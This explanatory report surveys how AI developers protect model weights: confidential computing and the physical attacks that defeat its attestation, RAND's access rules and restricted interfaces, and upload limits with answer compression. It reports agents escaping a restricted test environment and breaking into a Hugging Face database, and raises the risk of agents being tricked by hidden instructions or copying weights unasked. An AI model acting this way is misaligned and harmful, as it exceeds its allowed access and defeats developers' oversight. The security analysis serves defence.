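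It is less clear how far leading AI developers use these products to protect their own weights. Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs describes how to design such a system but doesn't claim that Claude runs on one. Many services use confidential computing instead to keep customers' questions and answers private from the company operating the servers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a system can protect the customer's data, the model or both, so a service advertised as confidential may not protect the weights from its own staff.

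Confidential computing slows some models more than others. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) compared the same H100 with and without it. Responses took about 21 percent longer with Mistral-7B (7 billion parameters) and 27 to 30 percent longer with Qwen3-30B-A3B (30 billion). The larger model probably slowed more because it is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, so it finishes its arithmetic sooner and the delay from encrypting data makes up more of the total time.

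The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports much lower overhead, at under 7 percent for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. The gap between 7 percent and 21 percent for models of similar size suggests that overhead depends heavily on the software and the method of measurement. All of these models have far fewer than a trillion parameters, and the H100 benchmark used a single GPU, so its result excludes the overhead of encrypting traffic between accelerators.

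Even a moderate slowdown is expensive for a large fleet. If protection reduced the number of tokens each server could handle by 20 percent, the developer would need 25 percent more servers to serve the same customers. The added servers would also hold weights, although every server would be better protected than before.

### Physical attacks since 2025

In 2025 researchers published three physical attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on the processors that confidential computing relies on. Each used a small device placed on the connection between a server's processor and its memory. According to SecurityWeek, Battering RAM and WireTap work only with DDR4, an older type of memory, while TEE.fail works with the newer DDR5 and against the latest protections from Intel and AMD.

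Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built the device described in *TEE.fail* for under $1,000, using second-hand equipment and simple tools. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. Attackers in OC1, the weakest class on RAND's scale, could afford the cheaper device, but few amateurs could also get inside a guarded data centre or take control of the server's software.

The attack works because the processors always encrypt the same data in the same place in memory to the same result, so someone watching the connection can recognise repetitions. The researchers used these patterns to recover the secret key that an Intel processor uses to prove it is genuine, which let them sign false attestations for machines with no protection. They also presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own, which let them run GPU work outside any enclave and still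 pass the check.

Chuang and colleagues' targets included blockchain services and a program for chatting with a language model, but not an AI company's weights. Their result still undermines the attestation that protects weights, because a key management service that accepts a false attestation would send the key to an unprotected machine. Guards at the developer's data centre wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker could recover a signing key from a processor they had bought. The service should therefore accept only a list of processors that the developer knows are in secure places. The researchers recommend such a list, and some blockchain services have begun to introduce one.

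*TEE.fail* (2025), by Chuang and colleagues, reports Intel's position that physical attacks of this type remain outside what its technology is meant to stop. AMD took the same position and planned no firmware updates, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for blockchain researchers. Intel also told Chuang's team that a software update couldn't fix the encryption in existing processors. Customers will probably have to wait for new hardware or rely on other safeguards.

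The manufacturers' position makes sense if a trustworthy company runs the data centre and controls who enters, but many buyers expect more. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, notes that cloud, AI, finance and defence companies rely heavily on these enclaves. For a developer with its own well-guarded buildings, confidential computing remains a strong defence against remote intruders and dishonest administrators. It doesn't meet RAND's physical condition for SL4, so the developer still needs locks, guards and inspections.

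Physical access isn't the only concern. *HyperTheft*, an attack that Unmitigated Risk lists under 2024, extracted model weights by studying patterns in encrypted data. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), a study of NVIDIA's system, found that data takes several routes between the central processor and the GPU, each with its own format and method of transfer. This complexity gives attackers more places to look for mistakes. NVIDIA also keeps much of the design secret, which makes it hard for independent researchers to check.

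### Weights on other companies' machines

Few developers own all the machines that run their models. Some rent servers from a cloud company and operate the service themselves. Others let a cloud company sell access to the model through its platform, such as Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft's Azure. Anthropic offers Claude through several of these platforms. Developers may also place models with smaller providers close to customers to reduce delays.

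Each arrangement adds people and systems that the developer doesn't control. The cloud company's technicians can reach the hardware, and its administrators may be able to copy or reconfigure a virtual machine without logging into it. An attacker who breaks into the cloud company may gain the same powers. Amazon says it designed its Nitro servers so that its own operators have no access to customers' data. Customers can't easily check this themselves, but the security company NCC Group has reviewed the claim.

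Confidential computing is especially attractive here. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that it lets one company run a chip, another secure it, and the customer control the data. A developer can thus use a cloud company's machines while trusting Intel and NVIDIA to keep that company away from the weights. But the cloud company physically holds the machines, and the chipmakers don't promise to stop an attacker with physical access.

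At SL3, RAND wants the weights on machines that no other organisation shares, in a part of the cloud reserved for sensitive data. At SL4, the developer's hardware needs at least a room of its own, and third parties must never have access to the weights or the protected system. RAND suspected that standard cloud services couldn't meet these requirements, though a specially arranged service might. A developer that rents whole buildings would find this easier to arrange than one that rents servers by the hour.

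Some companies rent computing from many separate owners. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes networks in which several GPUs join one protected virtual machine on equipment that the user has no reason to trust. The owner can open the equipment in private and take as long as necessary, so the 2025 attacks are much more serious here than in a guarded data centre.

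Weights are also exposed when a model runs on a customer's premises, which banks and government agencies may want so that their data stays inside the building. The developer gives the customer an encrypted file and releases the key only after attestation. It can also keep the key management service offline except when a server needs to load the model, which gives a thief fewer chances to request the key. But the customer's staff control the room, the power supply and the machine that holds the weights in memory. If the developer doesn't trust them with the weights, it has to rely on the hardware's protections, and the hardware's makers don't claim that these can withstand a determined person with physical access.

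## Research copies and the people who need access

A server that answers customers can run the same approved program for weeks. Researchers, however, write new code every day and run it on the model, so the developer can't restrict them to one approved program. Their work also produces new versions of the model, which need protection too.

A developer may need to keep only a few copies of the weights on disk, which is one argument that they are easy to guard. But a thief can also take the weights from a server's memory or get them through someone who works with them.

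### Four counts

A model's exposure depends on four separate numbers:

- stored copies on disk
- replicas in the memory of running servers
- people who can read the weights, and so copy the values somewhere else
- people and programs that can run code on a machine with the weights in memory

A developer could manage with just one stored copy of the weights for serving customers, one for research and a backup of each. The main reason to keep more is speed. A server with a 100-gigabit connection can fetch a 1-terabyte model from central storage in 80 seconds, but if 1,000 servers restart together, the storage has to send out 100 terabits a second to match that speed. It's easier to leave a copy on every server's own disk. A developer that wants fewer copies has to accept slower restarts or have the servers pass the weights to each other.

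The number of replicas depends on customer demand, and a popular model may need hundreds or thousands, however few copies are on disk.

In an ordinary research setup, everyone who can run code on the machines that hold the weights can also read them. Many researchers work in PyTorch, a programming library that treats a model's weights as ordinary variables, so code that runs the model can save the weights to a file with one more line. If 20 people manage a company's weights and 500 researchers use them, all 520 can make a copy unless the company adds further protection. A restricted interface lets the 500 researchers run the model, or even their own code, without letting them copy the weights.

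### What each kind of research needs

Fine-tuning multiplies copies quickly. If a team fully fine-tunes a 1-terabyte model in 20 different ways and keeps the results, it has another 20 terabytes of weights to protect. A method called low-rank adaptation avoids most of this. It leaves the original table of weights W alone and learns a small correction to it:

new W = W + B × A

If W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 100 million numbers. B can be 10,000 by 16 and A 16 by 10,000, so together they contain only 320,000 numbers. Twenty teams can then share one copy of the original and store their own small corrections. The method doesn't suit experiments that need to change the model more than a small correction allows.

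Someone who fine-tunes a model has to supply examples, choose settings and watch the loss, but doesn't need to see the weights. Developers already let customers fine-tune models through public interfaces, and RAND counts this as part of a model's public service. It is harder to restrict weight access for researchers who are inventing a new training method, because they have to change the code that updates the weights.

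Evaluators usually need even less access, since most tests only involve sending the model questions and scoring its answers, which they can do through a text interface. But they often need a version of the model that the public never sees. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes "helpful-only" variants, which lack the guardrails of the released model. Each variant may be another full set of weights, and its users can do harm with it even if they can't copy it.

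Interpretability research, the study of how a model reaches its answers, needs much more. Researchers record activations, the numbers that pass between layers as the model processes a text, and sometimes alter them to see how the answer changes. If a model has 100 layers and researchers record 10,000 activations per layer at 2 bytes each, every token produces 2 megabytes of data. Half a million tokens produce a terabyte, as much data as the model itself.

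Activations can also reveal the weights. Suppose a layer multiplies a list of inputs x by a table of weights W to produce y = W × x. A researcher who records x and y for 10,000 independent inputs can solve for all 100 million numbers in W, apart from rounding errors. Releasing unlimited activations through an interface is therefore not much safer than giving access to the file. It's better to run the analysis on the protected machine and release only the results, such as a chart. Some interpretability projects study the weights themselves, so their code needs the raw numbers, but the researcher may still need only a summary.

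Engineers debugging a model can often work from summaries too. If training suddenly goes wrong, the largest value and the average size of the weights in each layer may show where the problem started. To check whether a file was damaged in transit, an engineer can compare its digital fingerprint with the original's. Some faults affect only a few numbers, and the engineer may have to look at those directly, but they are a tiny fraction of the model.

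Performance engineers try to make the model run faster or on fewer processors. Speed depends mostly on the size and format of the weight tables, so the engineers can do much of their work on a dummy model filled with random numbers. They need the real weights to check whether quantization has damaged the answers and to see how a mixture-of-experts model distributes tokens among its sub-networks, since random weights would distribute them differently. A restricted interface can provide the measurements they need in both cases.

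Most of this work doesn't require a person to read the whole file, but a lot of it requires running that person's code alongside it. Performance engineers may never log in to the customer-facing servers, yet their code ends up on all of them.

### RAND's rules for copies and access

At SL1, RAND asks only that a company give the relevant groups of employees access and log which account used the weights and when. SL2 requires people to use a physical security key for each interaction, or at least whenever a short period, such as 60 seconds, has passed since they last confirmed their identity. The whole relevant development team may still have access.

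SL2 also allows unregistered copies. A researcher may copy the weights to another server if the new copy meets the same rules on encryption, access and logging. The company must either block copies that break the rules or search its network for them regularly. This is a reasonable compromise against outside hackers of modest skill, but RAND didn't design SL2 to stop insiders and calls them one of the biggest remaining risks at that level.

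Some companies may not have met even the SL2 rule against keeping weights on laptops. In *Security*, a talk that the AI safety organisation FAR.AI published after RAND's study, the speaker said weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected this to become less common.

RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so it no longer lets researchers make their own copies. The company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and may have separate copies for training, research and serving customers. Anyone who wants another copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security.

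Access also becomes temporary at SL3, and at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. Security staff review sensitive actions before they happen, which RAND admits may cause significant delays. Employees who can reach the weights go through extensive screening every six months, and the company trains all staff to report suspicious behaviour. In almost 40 percent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, according to an American defence department report that RAND cites.

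### Three kinds of restricted interface

SL3 also bars everyone, including authorised staff, from reading the weights directly. Authorised staff must use what RAND calls a "permitted interface", and RAND suggests three kinds.

The most restrictive option offers only functions that the security team has checked. Customers send text and receive tokens, and possibly the scores behind them. (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* showed that full scores reveal the last layer, but its method doesn't recover earlier layers.) Trusted researchers get two more functions for training. The first runs the model forwards on lists of numbers that represent tokens and returns the final layer's results. The researcher calculates how the error would change with each result and sends this back. The second function then works backwards through the layers and returns how the error would change with each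 input number. This lets the researcher try many measures of error without direct access to the weights.

The security team has to check such functions carefully because one that looks harmless can leak all the weights. A function that returns one weight at a time will return them all if someone calls it often enough. RAND gives a less obvious example, in which the server runs any measure of error that a researcher writes and returns the result. Measures of error often include the weights for good reasons, such as penalizing large weights, but a researcher could write one that equals the first weight, then another that equals the second, and so on.

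RAND's second kind of interface lets researchers run any code but limits how much data can come out. RAND suggests letting out less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year in total. In one of its examples, researchers freely upload code and data to a server that can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, even a 4-bit copy of a trillion-parameter model, about half a terabyte, would take more than 140 years to send.

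RAND's other example is much looser, giving each approved researcher a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. A single researcher could take out 12 gigabytes a year, more than 1 percent of a 1-terabyte model. Fifty accounts could take out half a terabyte in ten months. Fifty researchers seem unlikely to conspire for that long, but an intruder who controlled the system that manages their accounts wouldn't need their help. The company would need to limit the combined output as well as each person's.

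A small quota would also require interpretability researchers to do nearly all their analysis on the server, because at 2 megabytes of activations per token, 1 gigabyte covers only 500 tokens. RAND acknowledges that developers may need new tools to keep people from using up their quota by accident.

The third kind is an isolated network. Engineers can run any code and see any output, including the weights, but the computers have no outside connections and nobody may bring electronic devices in or out. This protects the weights because a person can carry away only a little in memory or on paper. If a printed page holds 3 kilobytes, a terabyte fills more than 300 million pages. RAND considers this setup promising for the most flexible work, but it is expensive and hard to offer to many people. Hidden devices may also become harder to detect.

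RAND sets different limits on the number of people for different kinds of access:

| Access at SL3 | What it allows | RAND's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Text interface | Sending text and receiving tokens or scores | None, and the public may use it indirectly |
| Training functions | Running the model forwards and backwards on chosen inputs | Trusted researchers, with no number given |
| Output-limited server | Running any code and taking out a little data | 100 people |
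| Isolated network | Running any code and seeing any output inside the room | 50 people |
| Authority to copy | Making another complete set of weights | 20 people |

These limits would have required big changes at many companies in 2024. RAND noted that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and interpretability, met none of its three standards because they gave the user full access to the weights. To reach SL3, a company with such workflows has to replace the tools its researchers use as well as remove names from its access list.

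### How many people should have access

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the company cuts the number sharply, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified.

Simple arithmetic supports the first group. If each of n people has a chance p of giving an attacker access in a given year, through bribery, threats or a hacked account, and the cases are independent, the chance that at least one does so is:

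1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.1 percent, this is about 2 percent for 20 people, nearly 10 percent for 100 and 63 percent for 1,000. Nobody knows the real value of p, which surely varies from person to person. Attackers choose their targets, and a large staff gives them more people to choose from. A smaller group is also easier to screen and watch.

The second group argues that a company that lets only 20 people work closely with its best model will find out more slowly what the model can do and how to fix its faults. Some of the lost work would be safety research, including interpretability. RAND found that, at the upper security levels, its experts disagreed most about measures that would seriously harm productivity, collaboration and culture. They also disagreed about how much those measures would help. Giving fewer employees access does nothing to stop an attacker who can break into the servers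 directly.

RAND's approach makes the number of people with access matter less. If hundreds of researchers can use the weights through restricted interfaces, the company can let very few people copy them without stopping everyone else's work. RAND's SL3 limits allow only 20 people to make copies, which would satisfy those who wanted a limit in the low tens, while many more can run experiments.

I find no reason in the arithmetic to doubt this approach, but it moves the risk rather than removing it.

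A flaw in the interface could expose the weights to everyone who uses it, and the engineers who maintain it become attractive targets. RAND therefore wants the code that handles the weights to be short and simple, with as little outside software as possible.

### What developers say they do

Developers publish little about who can reach their weights. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 statement in which OpenAI said it didn't distribute unreleased weights to anyone except its partner Microsoft. Other outsiders used its most capable models through an online interface. The statement doesn't specify how many people at either company had access.

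In October 2024, Anthropic described plans, which it called non-binding, to end permanent high-privilege access to weights and give researchers tools that work without direct access. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is the company's own standard and is different from RAND's SL3.

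Under ASL-3, an Anthropic employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. A thief who takes over one employee's account therefore still needs a second person's approval. Anthropic also requires extra reviews for some changes to code repositories that contain weights or security systems. Companies that host its models must have equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its next steps, so the controls evidently didn't yet apply everywhere.

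ASL-3 covers fewer insiders than RAND's SL3. Anthropic classes insiders as "basic" or "sophisticated" by their access rather than their skill, and the standard aims to protect only against basic insiders, who have neither permanent nor temporary access to systems that process weights. It leaves out sophisticated insiders, who have permanent access or can request temporary access and are therefore the employees best placed to steal the weights.

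Anthropic widened this exclusion in the same month that it activated ASL-3. According to Anthropic, the earlier wording explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic doesn't claim to be highly protected against the employees it added to the exclusion, but the rule requiring a second person's approval does apply to them.

The definition is also hard to apply to cloud companies, where some people control the machines that process the weights but aren't allowed to use the weights. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes the definition to dispute that Anthropic meets its standard.

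The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, 2026, commits the company to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections. It also describes a plan to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, including both people and AI systems. Logs can discourage theft and help identify a thief, but they can stop a theft in progress only if someone acts on a warning before the weights have been fully copied.

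Anthropic goes further in its recommendations for the whole industry. It thinks that once AI can automate research in key fields, including AI itself, a developer should show that even malicious insiders with the highest access wouldn't gain much ability to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls on everyone up to the chief executive. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally, so they are a goal rather than a description of its present security.

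### AI agents as account holders

RAND wrote its limits in 2024 with people in mind, but developers now also give engineering work to AI agents, programs in which a model runs commands and edits files to complete a task. Transformer reports that, by Anthropic's account, Claude writes more than 80 percent of the company's internal code. It also reports that OpenAI increased the share of its computing power spent on writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months.

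An agent can write most code without the weights, but to run experiments on a model, it needs the same access as a researcher would. If it uses an employee's account, it can reach everything the employee can. An agent can't be bribed, but someone may be able to trick it with instructions hidden in a file or web page. Transformer raises the possibility that a malicious employee could use an agent to hand over weights, or that an agent could copy them out without being asked.

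In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on models without their usual guardrails had escaped a restricted environment during a test of hacking skills and broken into a database at Hugging Face.

A developer can start new agents much faster than it can hire researchers, so a data quota on each account may do little to limit the total sent out. If 1,000 agents each had RAND's example quota of 1 gigabyte a month, they could send out a complete 1-terabyte model in a month. RAND's example also sets a hard limit on the number of accounts or identities with a quota, which would cover agents if the company counted them. Requiring a person to approve each request would help too, but someone who has to approve hundreds a day is unlikely to read them all carefully.

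## How large size can limit theft over a network

A developer can cap the total amount of data that leaves the building where the weights are stored, whoever sends it. This cap, called an egress limit or upload limit, is the main way to use the size of the weights to protect them. A separate quota for each account gives little protection if there are enough accounts.

Ryan Greenblatt set out the argument in 2024 in the Redwood Research post on upload limits. He doesn't claim to have invented the idea, which he thinks several people had independently. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

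1. The weights of a leading model are very large.
2. The data that has to leave the servers for legitimate reasons, mostly answers to customers, is small by comparison.
3. A simple device can cap the total outflow, even if an attacker controls the servers.
4. So an attacker who controls every server still can't send out the weights in a useful time.

The first premise holds for any model that fills a terabyte. The second is the least certain because it depends on how many people use the model and what they use it for.

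### How long a theft would take

The time a thief needs follows from two quantities:

time = size of the weights ÷ outflow the thief can use

Stealing a 1-terabyte model takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. Many homes have a gigabit connection and data centres have much faster ones, so a terabyte is only hard to move if somebody has deliberately restricted the connection.

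The thief can't normally use the whole connection, because customers are using it too. If a site caps traffic at 10 megabits per second and the thief gets a tenth of that, the theft again takes 93 days. To go faster, the thief has to crowd out customers' answers, disguise the weights as answers, or compress the weights first.

A developer can set the cap to prevent a complete theft or to delay one. Prevention is more ambitious and requires keeping the total outflow below the size of the weights for as long as the model has to stay secret. For a 1-terabyte model that must stay secret for a year, that means an average of no more than 2.7 gigabytes a day, or about a quarter of a megabit per second. The cap then works even if nobody notices the intruder. A cap that only stretches a theft from minutes to a week is enough if the security team reliably finds intruders within a day, but it helps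 little if intruders can stay hidden for months.

Greenblatt suggests that developers could make slow thefts harder still by regularly shuffling a model's neurons, the units that make up its layers. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so if the developer swaps two of them and makes the matching swap in the next layer's weights, the model gives the same answers as before. A thief who copied the file over 93 days would then end up with pieces in many different orders. The thief could sort each piece into a standard order before sending it, but Greenblatt thinks that would be hard to do without attracting attention. He reports no test of this.

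### Putting the cap on the cable

A limit on outgoing data has to be enforced by separate equipment on the outgoing cable, because an attacker who controls the servers can switch off a limit in their software. Roy Rinberg's 2026 post *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* gives the example of a processor whose only outgoing wire carries at most 100 gigabytes a day. An attacker who takes over the processor completely would still need at least ten days to send out a 1-terabyte model.

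This equipment can be much simpler than most security products. It has to count bits and stop passing them on when the allowance runs out, but it doesn't have to recognise an attack or understand the data. Simple equipment is easier to inspect and has fewer places for mistakes.

Greenblatt sketches a data centre built around this idea. The building has thick walls, radio shielding, and a single entrance for people, electricity and cables. Splitters on the outgoing fibre send the same light to several independent counters, some made by different manufacturing processes so that one hidden flaw can't disable them all. The outgoing cable is also physically too slow to carry the model out quickly, even if every counter fails. Incoming data can use separate one-way cables, so engineers can still install software and customers can send long documents.

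The design also has to account for less obvious outflows, such as information that compromised servers could encode in the timing of their messages and the remote access engineers need to manage the machines. Greenblatt thinks a developer could keep both very small. Anyone leaving the building would be searched and scanned, because a cap on outgoing network data wouldn't stop someone from carrying out a storage drive. The cap also wouldn't stop an intruder from running the model on the developer's own servers. Greenblatt says he isn't a security expert and that no expert had reviewed the post, so his proposal is an untested sketch of what might work.

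### Greenblatt's estimate of lifetime output

The second premise depends on how much text a model produces before its developer replaces it. Greenblatt estimated this from the economics of training. According to the widely used Chinchilla scaling laws, a developer gets the most capability from a given amount of computing by training on about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with N parameters would be trained on about 20N tokens.

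Greenblatt then argued that the tokens a company's best model handles in use probably won't exceed its training tokens by more than a factor of 10 or 100, and might be fewer. A company that expected much heavier use would do better to spend more on training a better model. This gives a range of roughly 20N to 2,000N tokens. At 2 bytes per token and 1 byte per parameter, these tokens would take up 40 to 4,000 times as much space as the weights.

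Much of that never has to leave the building. Most tokens are part of the customers' own prompts, which the servers read but don't need to send back. Some models write out long reasoning that the customer doesn't see, and some systems generate several answers and send only the best. Allowing for this, Greenblatt concluded that total output probably wouldn't be more than a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten) larger than the model. With heavy compression, he thought it might even be somewhat smaller.

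The uncompressed estimate offers limited reassurance, because a model that sends out 1,000 times its own size in a year sends out the equivalent of its weights about every nine hours. A cap that allows this much output can't achieve the more ambitious aim, and it leaves the security team little time to respond.

In another example, Greenblatt supposed that a far larger model, GPT-6, would take up 100 terabytes and write a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people. If compression reduced each token to a tenth of a bit, all these books would fit in 10 terabytes, a tenth of the model's size. If the model were only 1 terabyte, the same books would take up ten times as much space as the weights.

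He gave about a 25 percent chance that upload limits could fairly cheaply force attackers to get past a data centre's physical security, and about a 60 percent chance that they would be a useful line of defence, without strong guarantees. In a later comment on the Redwood Research post, he called the strategy "somewhat less compelling" because developers, particularly OpenAI, had moved towards smaller models. Hidden reasoning partly offset this change, because it uses a lot of computing but sends little to the customer. Another reader replied that the shift was temporary and that models would grow again from 2026. Mistral's releases are consistent with that prediction, since Large 4 has over 50 percent more parameters than Large 3, but one company's models aren't enough to confirm it.

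### What current traffic implies

OpenAI's developer interface was handling 8.64 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, but that figure probably includes the tokens customers sent in. At DeepSeek, output made up about 22 percent of the total. If OpenAI's proportion was similar, its interface produced about 1.87 trillion tokens a day.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) treats 2 bytes per token as a reasonable level of compression. With that compression, the interface sent out about 3.7 terabytes a day, enough to carry a 1-terabyte model every six and a half hours. An update to Greenblatt's post cites an earlier statement by Altman that all of OpenAI generated about 100 billion words a day, or roughly 130 billion tokens. Output therefore seems to have grown about fourteenfold, and the size of the weights has probably grown less.

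This estimate could be wrong in either direction. It covers several models, and the best one may have produced only a fraction of the tokens. Some of the tokens were hidden reasoning that didn't need to leave. But the figure excludes ChatGPT and is now a year old.

The table compares this service with two smaller ones. Its first row assumes 500 researchers who each take out a million tokens a day. That is more than they could read, since someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours covers 120,000 words. The last column assumes that the thief can take data out as fast as the service sends out all its legitimate output, so a real theft would usually take longer.

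| Setting | Output tokens a day | Data a day | Time to send 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal research cluster with 500 users | 500 million | 1 gigabyte | 2.7 years |
| Site as busy as DeepSeek's whole service in early 2025 | 168 billion | 336 gigabytes | 3 days |
| OpenAI's developer interface in October 2025 (estimate) | 1.87 trillion | 3.7 terabytes | 6.4 hours |

A research cluster can have a tight cap on its output because most of that output goes to people, who read slowly. Automated work is the exception. One reader of the Redwood Research post pointed out that an employee may want to use an ordinary work computer to run thousands of test questions and analyse all the answers, or to download a server's logs. Greenblatt's solution is to put the researchers' computers in a second protected area beside the servers. Large amounts of data can pass between the two areas, though still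 under a limit, and far less can leave them. The developer then has to secure the researchers' area too.

A single site serving customers needs a looser cap, partly because demand varies. DeepSeek used about 22 percent more servers at its busiest than on average. If its outgoing data rose in proportion, a cap that just covered the peak would leave about 75 gigabytes a day unused. A thief could use that capacity to send out a 1-terabyte model in two weeks without delaying any customer's answer. The developer could add a daily or monthly allowance, but would have to cut off customers if demand unexpectedly exceeded the allowance.

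Newer hardware also concentrates more output in one place. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a unit of 72 GPUs running DeepSeek's R1 model needs to send about 1.4 megabytes a second at high throughput, or a terabyte in just over eight days. In their tests, a service that produced one image every two seconds sent bursts of about 700 kilobytes a second, far more than a text service answering at the same rate. They were studying limits on the connections between servers as a way to show outsiders that nobody is training a large model, but the same data would have to pass through an egress limit to reach customers.

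A cap on a worldwide service's total output is a weak defense. Suppose OpenAI's estimated output came equally from 20 sites, each with a complete copy of the weights. A thief inside one site would need more than five days to send out a terabyte, but a thief who exploited the same flaw at all 20 could take a different twentieth from each and finish in 6.4 hours. Small leaks also add up at this scale. Another reader of the post imagined servers that leak 128 bytes in each conversation. With a billion conversations a month, a thief could collect a terabyte in under eight months.

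A developer that runs its model at many sites must also send the weights to each one, and a cap on outgoing data strict enough to stop a thief would also block these transfers. The developer must either make an exception, which an attacker might exploit, or deliver the weights on encrypted drives.

### Compressing the answers

A developer can set a lower cap if the answers take up less space. Ordinary compression programs look for repeated patterns in a file. A language model does much better, because it can predict the next token, and a predictable token takes very little data to transmit. With a method called arithmetic coding, a token to which the model gives probability p takes about:

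bits = log₂(1 ÷ p)

A token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit to encode, and one with a probability of 99 percent takes about a seventieth of a bit. Without any prediction, a choice among 100,000 tokens takes nearly 17 bits.

Greenblatt proposed splitting the service between two data centres. The inner one holds the protected model and has an outgoing cable with limited capacity. The outer one serves customers and has no copy of the protected weights. Both hold a weaker model whose loss the developer can accept. The outer centre passes a customer's question to the inner one, where the protected model writes an answer. The inner centre uses the weaker model's probability for each token to compress the answer into a short code, which it sends out. The outer centre uses its own copy of the weaker model to turn the code back into text.

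Greenblatt hoped for a tenth of a bit per token at best. His colleague Fabien Roger tested the idea on pairs of small models from the Pythia family and got below 1 bit per token. Greenblatt thought a tenth of a bit was unlikely without further measures, such as training the protected model to give answers that the weaker one can easily predict.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested several ways to compress text further. Their first method reproduces the text exactly. They sorted real chatbot conversations by topic and used low-rank adaptation to make a version of Mistral-7B for each of ten topics. The unadapted model compressed the text to 18 percent of its original size. Using the right version for each topic reduced this to 9 percent, or 10 percent when software chose the version from the customer's question alone. By the same measure, the common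 compression program gzip reached 77 percent.

If compression reduced output to 9 percent of its original size, the site in the table's second row would send out 30 gigabytes a day instead of 336. A thief sending out data at that rate would need 33 days to steal a 1-terabyte model instead of three. For OpenAI's interface, the time would rise from 6.4 hours to about three days. Compression gives one site's security team a useful delay, but a popular service's compressed output over a year would still be far larger than the weights.

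The second method rewrites the text before compressing it. Rinberg and colleagues asked Claude Opus, a large Anthropic model, to rewrite its solutions to competition mathematics problems as briefly as possible. Compression alone reduced the solutions to 7.3 percent of their original size. Rewriting them first reduced them to 3.9 percent, or 3.4 percent if the system made ten versions and kept the smallest. Choosing the smallest version changed accuracy by only a few percentage points, but the researchers didn't measure whether the answers were as clear or as useful for teaching.

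In the third method, Claude Haiku, a smaller model outside the protected area, attempts the problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its solution. Opus answers them, and Haiku revises its work. Both sides can run Haiku and get the same questions, so only Opus's ten answers have to cross the boundary, at 1 bit each. Those 10 bits are between 0.06 and 0.4 percent of the size of a full answer from Opus.

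Rinberg and colleagues report that this recovered 23 to 72 percent of the gap between Haiku and Opus on easier problem sets and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. The 72 percent figure comes from only 12 problems.

Haiku achieved most of the improvement without Opus. When Haiku answered its own questions, it corrected 19 percent of the school mathematics problems that only stronger models had solved, compared with 23 percent when Opus answered. On one set of algebra problems, Haiku did slightly better without Opus's help. Opus also had the correct solutions when it answered the questions, which it wouldn't have with a real customer. The experiment shows that ten bits can sometimes correct a mistake, but it doesn't show that a company could sell access to its best model this way. The tests didn't include open-ended tasks such as advice or creative writing.

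Even exact compression has practical difficulties. Both copies of the weaker model have to calculate identical probabilities, and small rounding differences between machines can make the rest of an answer unreadable. Customers also expect to see text as the model writes it, but if the inner centre sent ten compressed tokens at a time in separate internet packets, each packet's address and control information would take up far more space than the text. Greenblatt suggests combining answers to many customers in each message and designing a more compact protocol for the link. The developer would also have to pay to run the weaker model at both ends.

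### Who uses upload limits

Anthropic introduced preliminary egress bandwidth controls with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. They were among more than 100 new controls, and the company described them as more experimental than the rest. It expected to lower the bandwidth limits over time until an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before anyone noticed. The limits are therefore meant to slow a theft enough for it to be detected. Unusual bandwidth use is itself a warning sign, and Anthropic's security systems can block the suspicious traffic.

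Anthropic's report doesn't include the limits, so outsiders can't use the formula to work out how much time they provide. The company's ASL-3 standard covers broad, untargeted attacks by state-sponsored programs, but it isn't meant to stop programs that specifically target the company. Anthropic reported that setting limits had the immediate benefit of forcing it to find out how data was leaving its systems. It also described the controls as preparation for possibly moving the weights to networks with no outside connection.

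Anthropic appears to have kept the limits. Rinberg has since written that the company adopted them to prevent theft of its weights. Its current policy commits it to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections. Two of the compression study's authors work at Anthropic. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin discussed upload limits in July 2026, they named only Anthropic as an example of a developer that uses them.

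RAND calls for hardware to enforce output limits at SL4, so that an attacker can't remove them by changing software. Its experts disagreed about whether such limits work and whether they are worth the cost. Some of the disagreement may come from the range of systems to which the limits could apply. A hardware limit on a research cluster can make a network theft take years. On a busy public service, the same limit may delay the theft by a few days and require the developer to redesign how it delivers answers.

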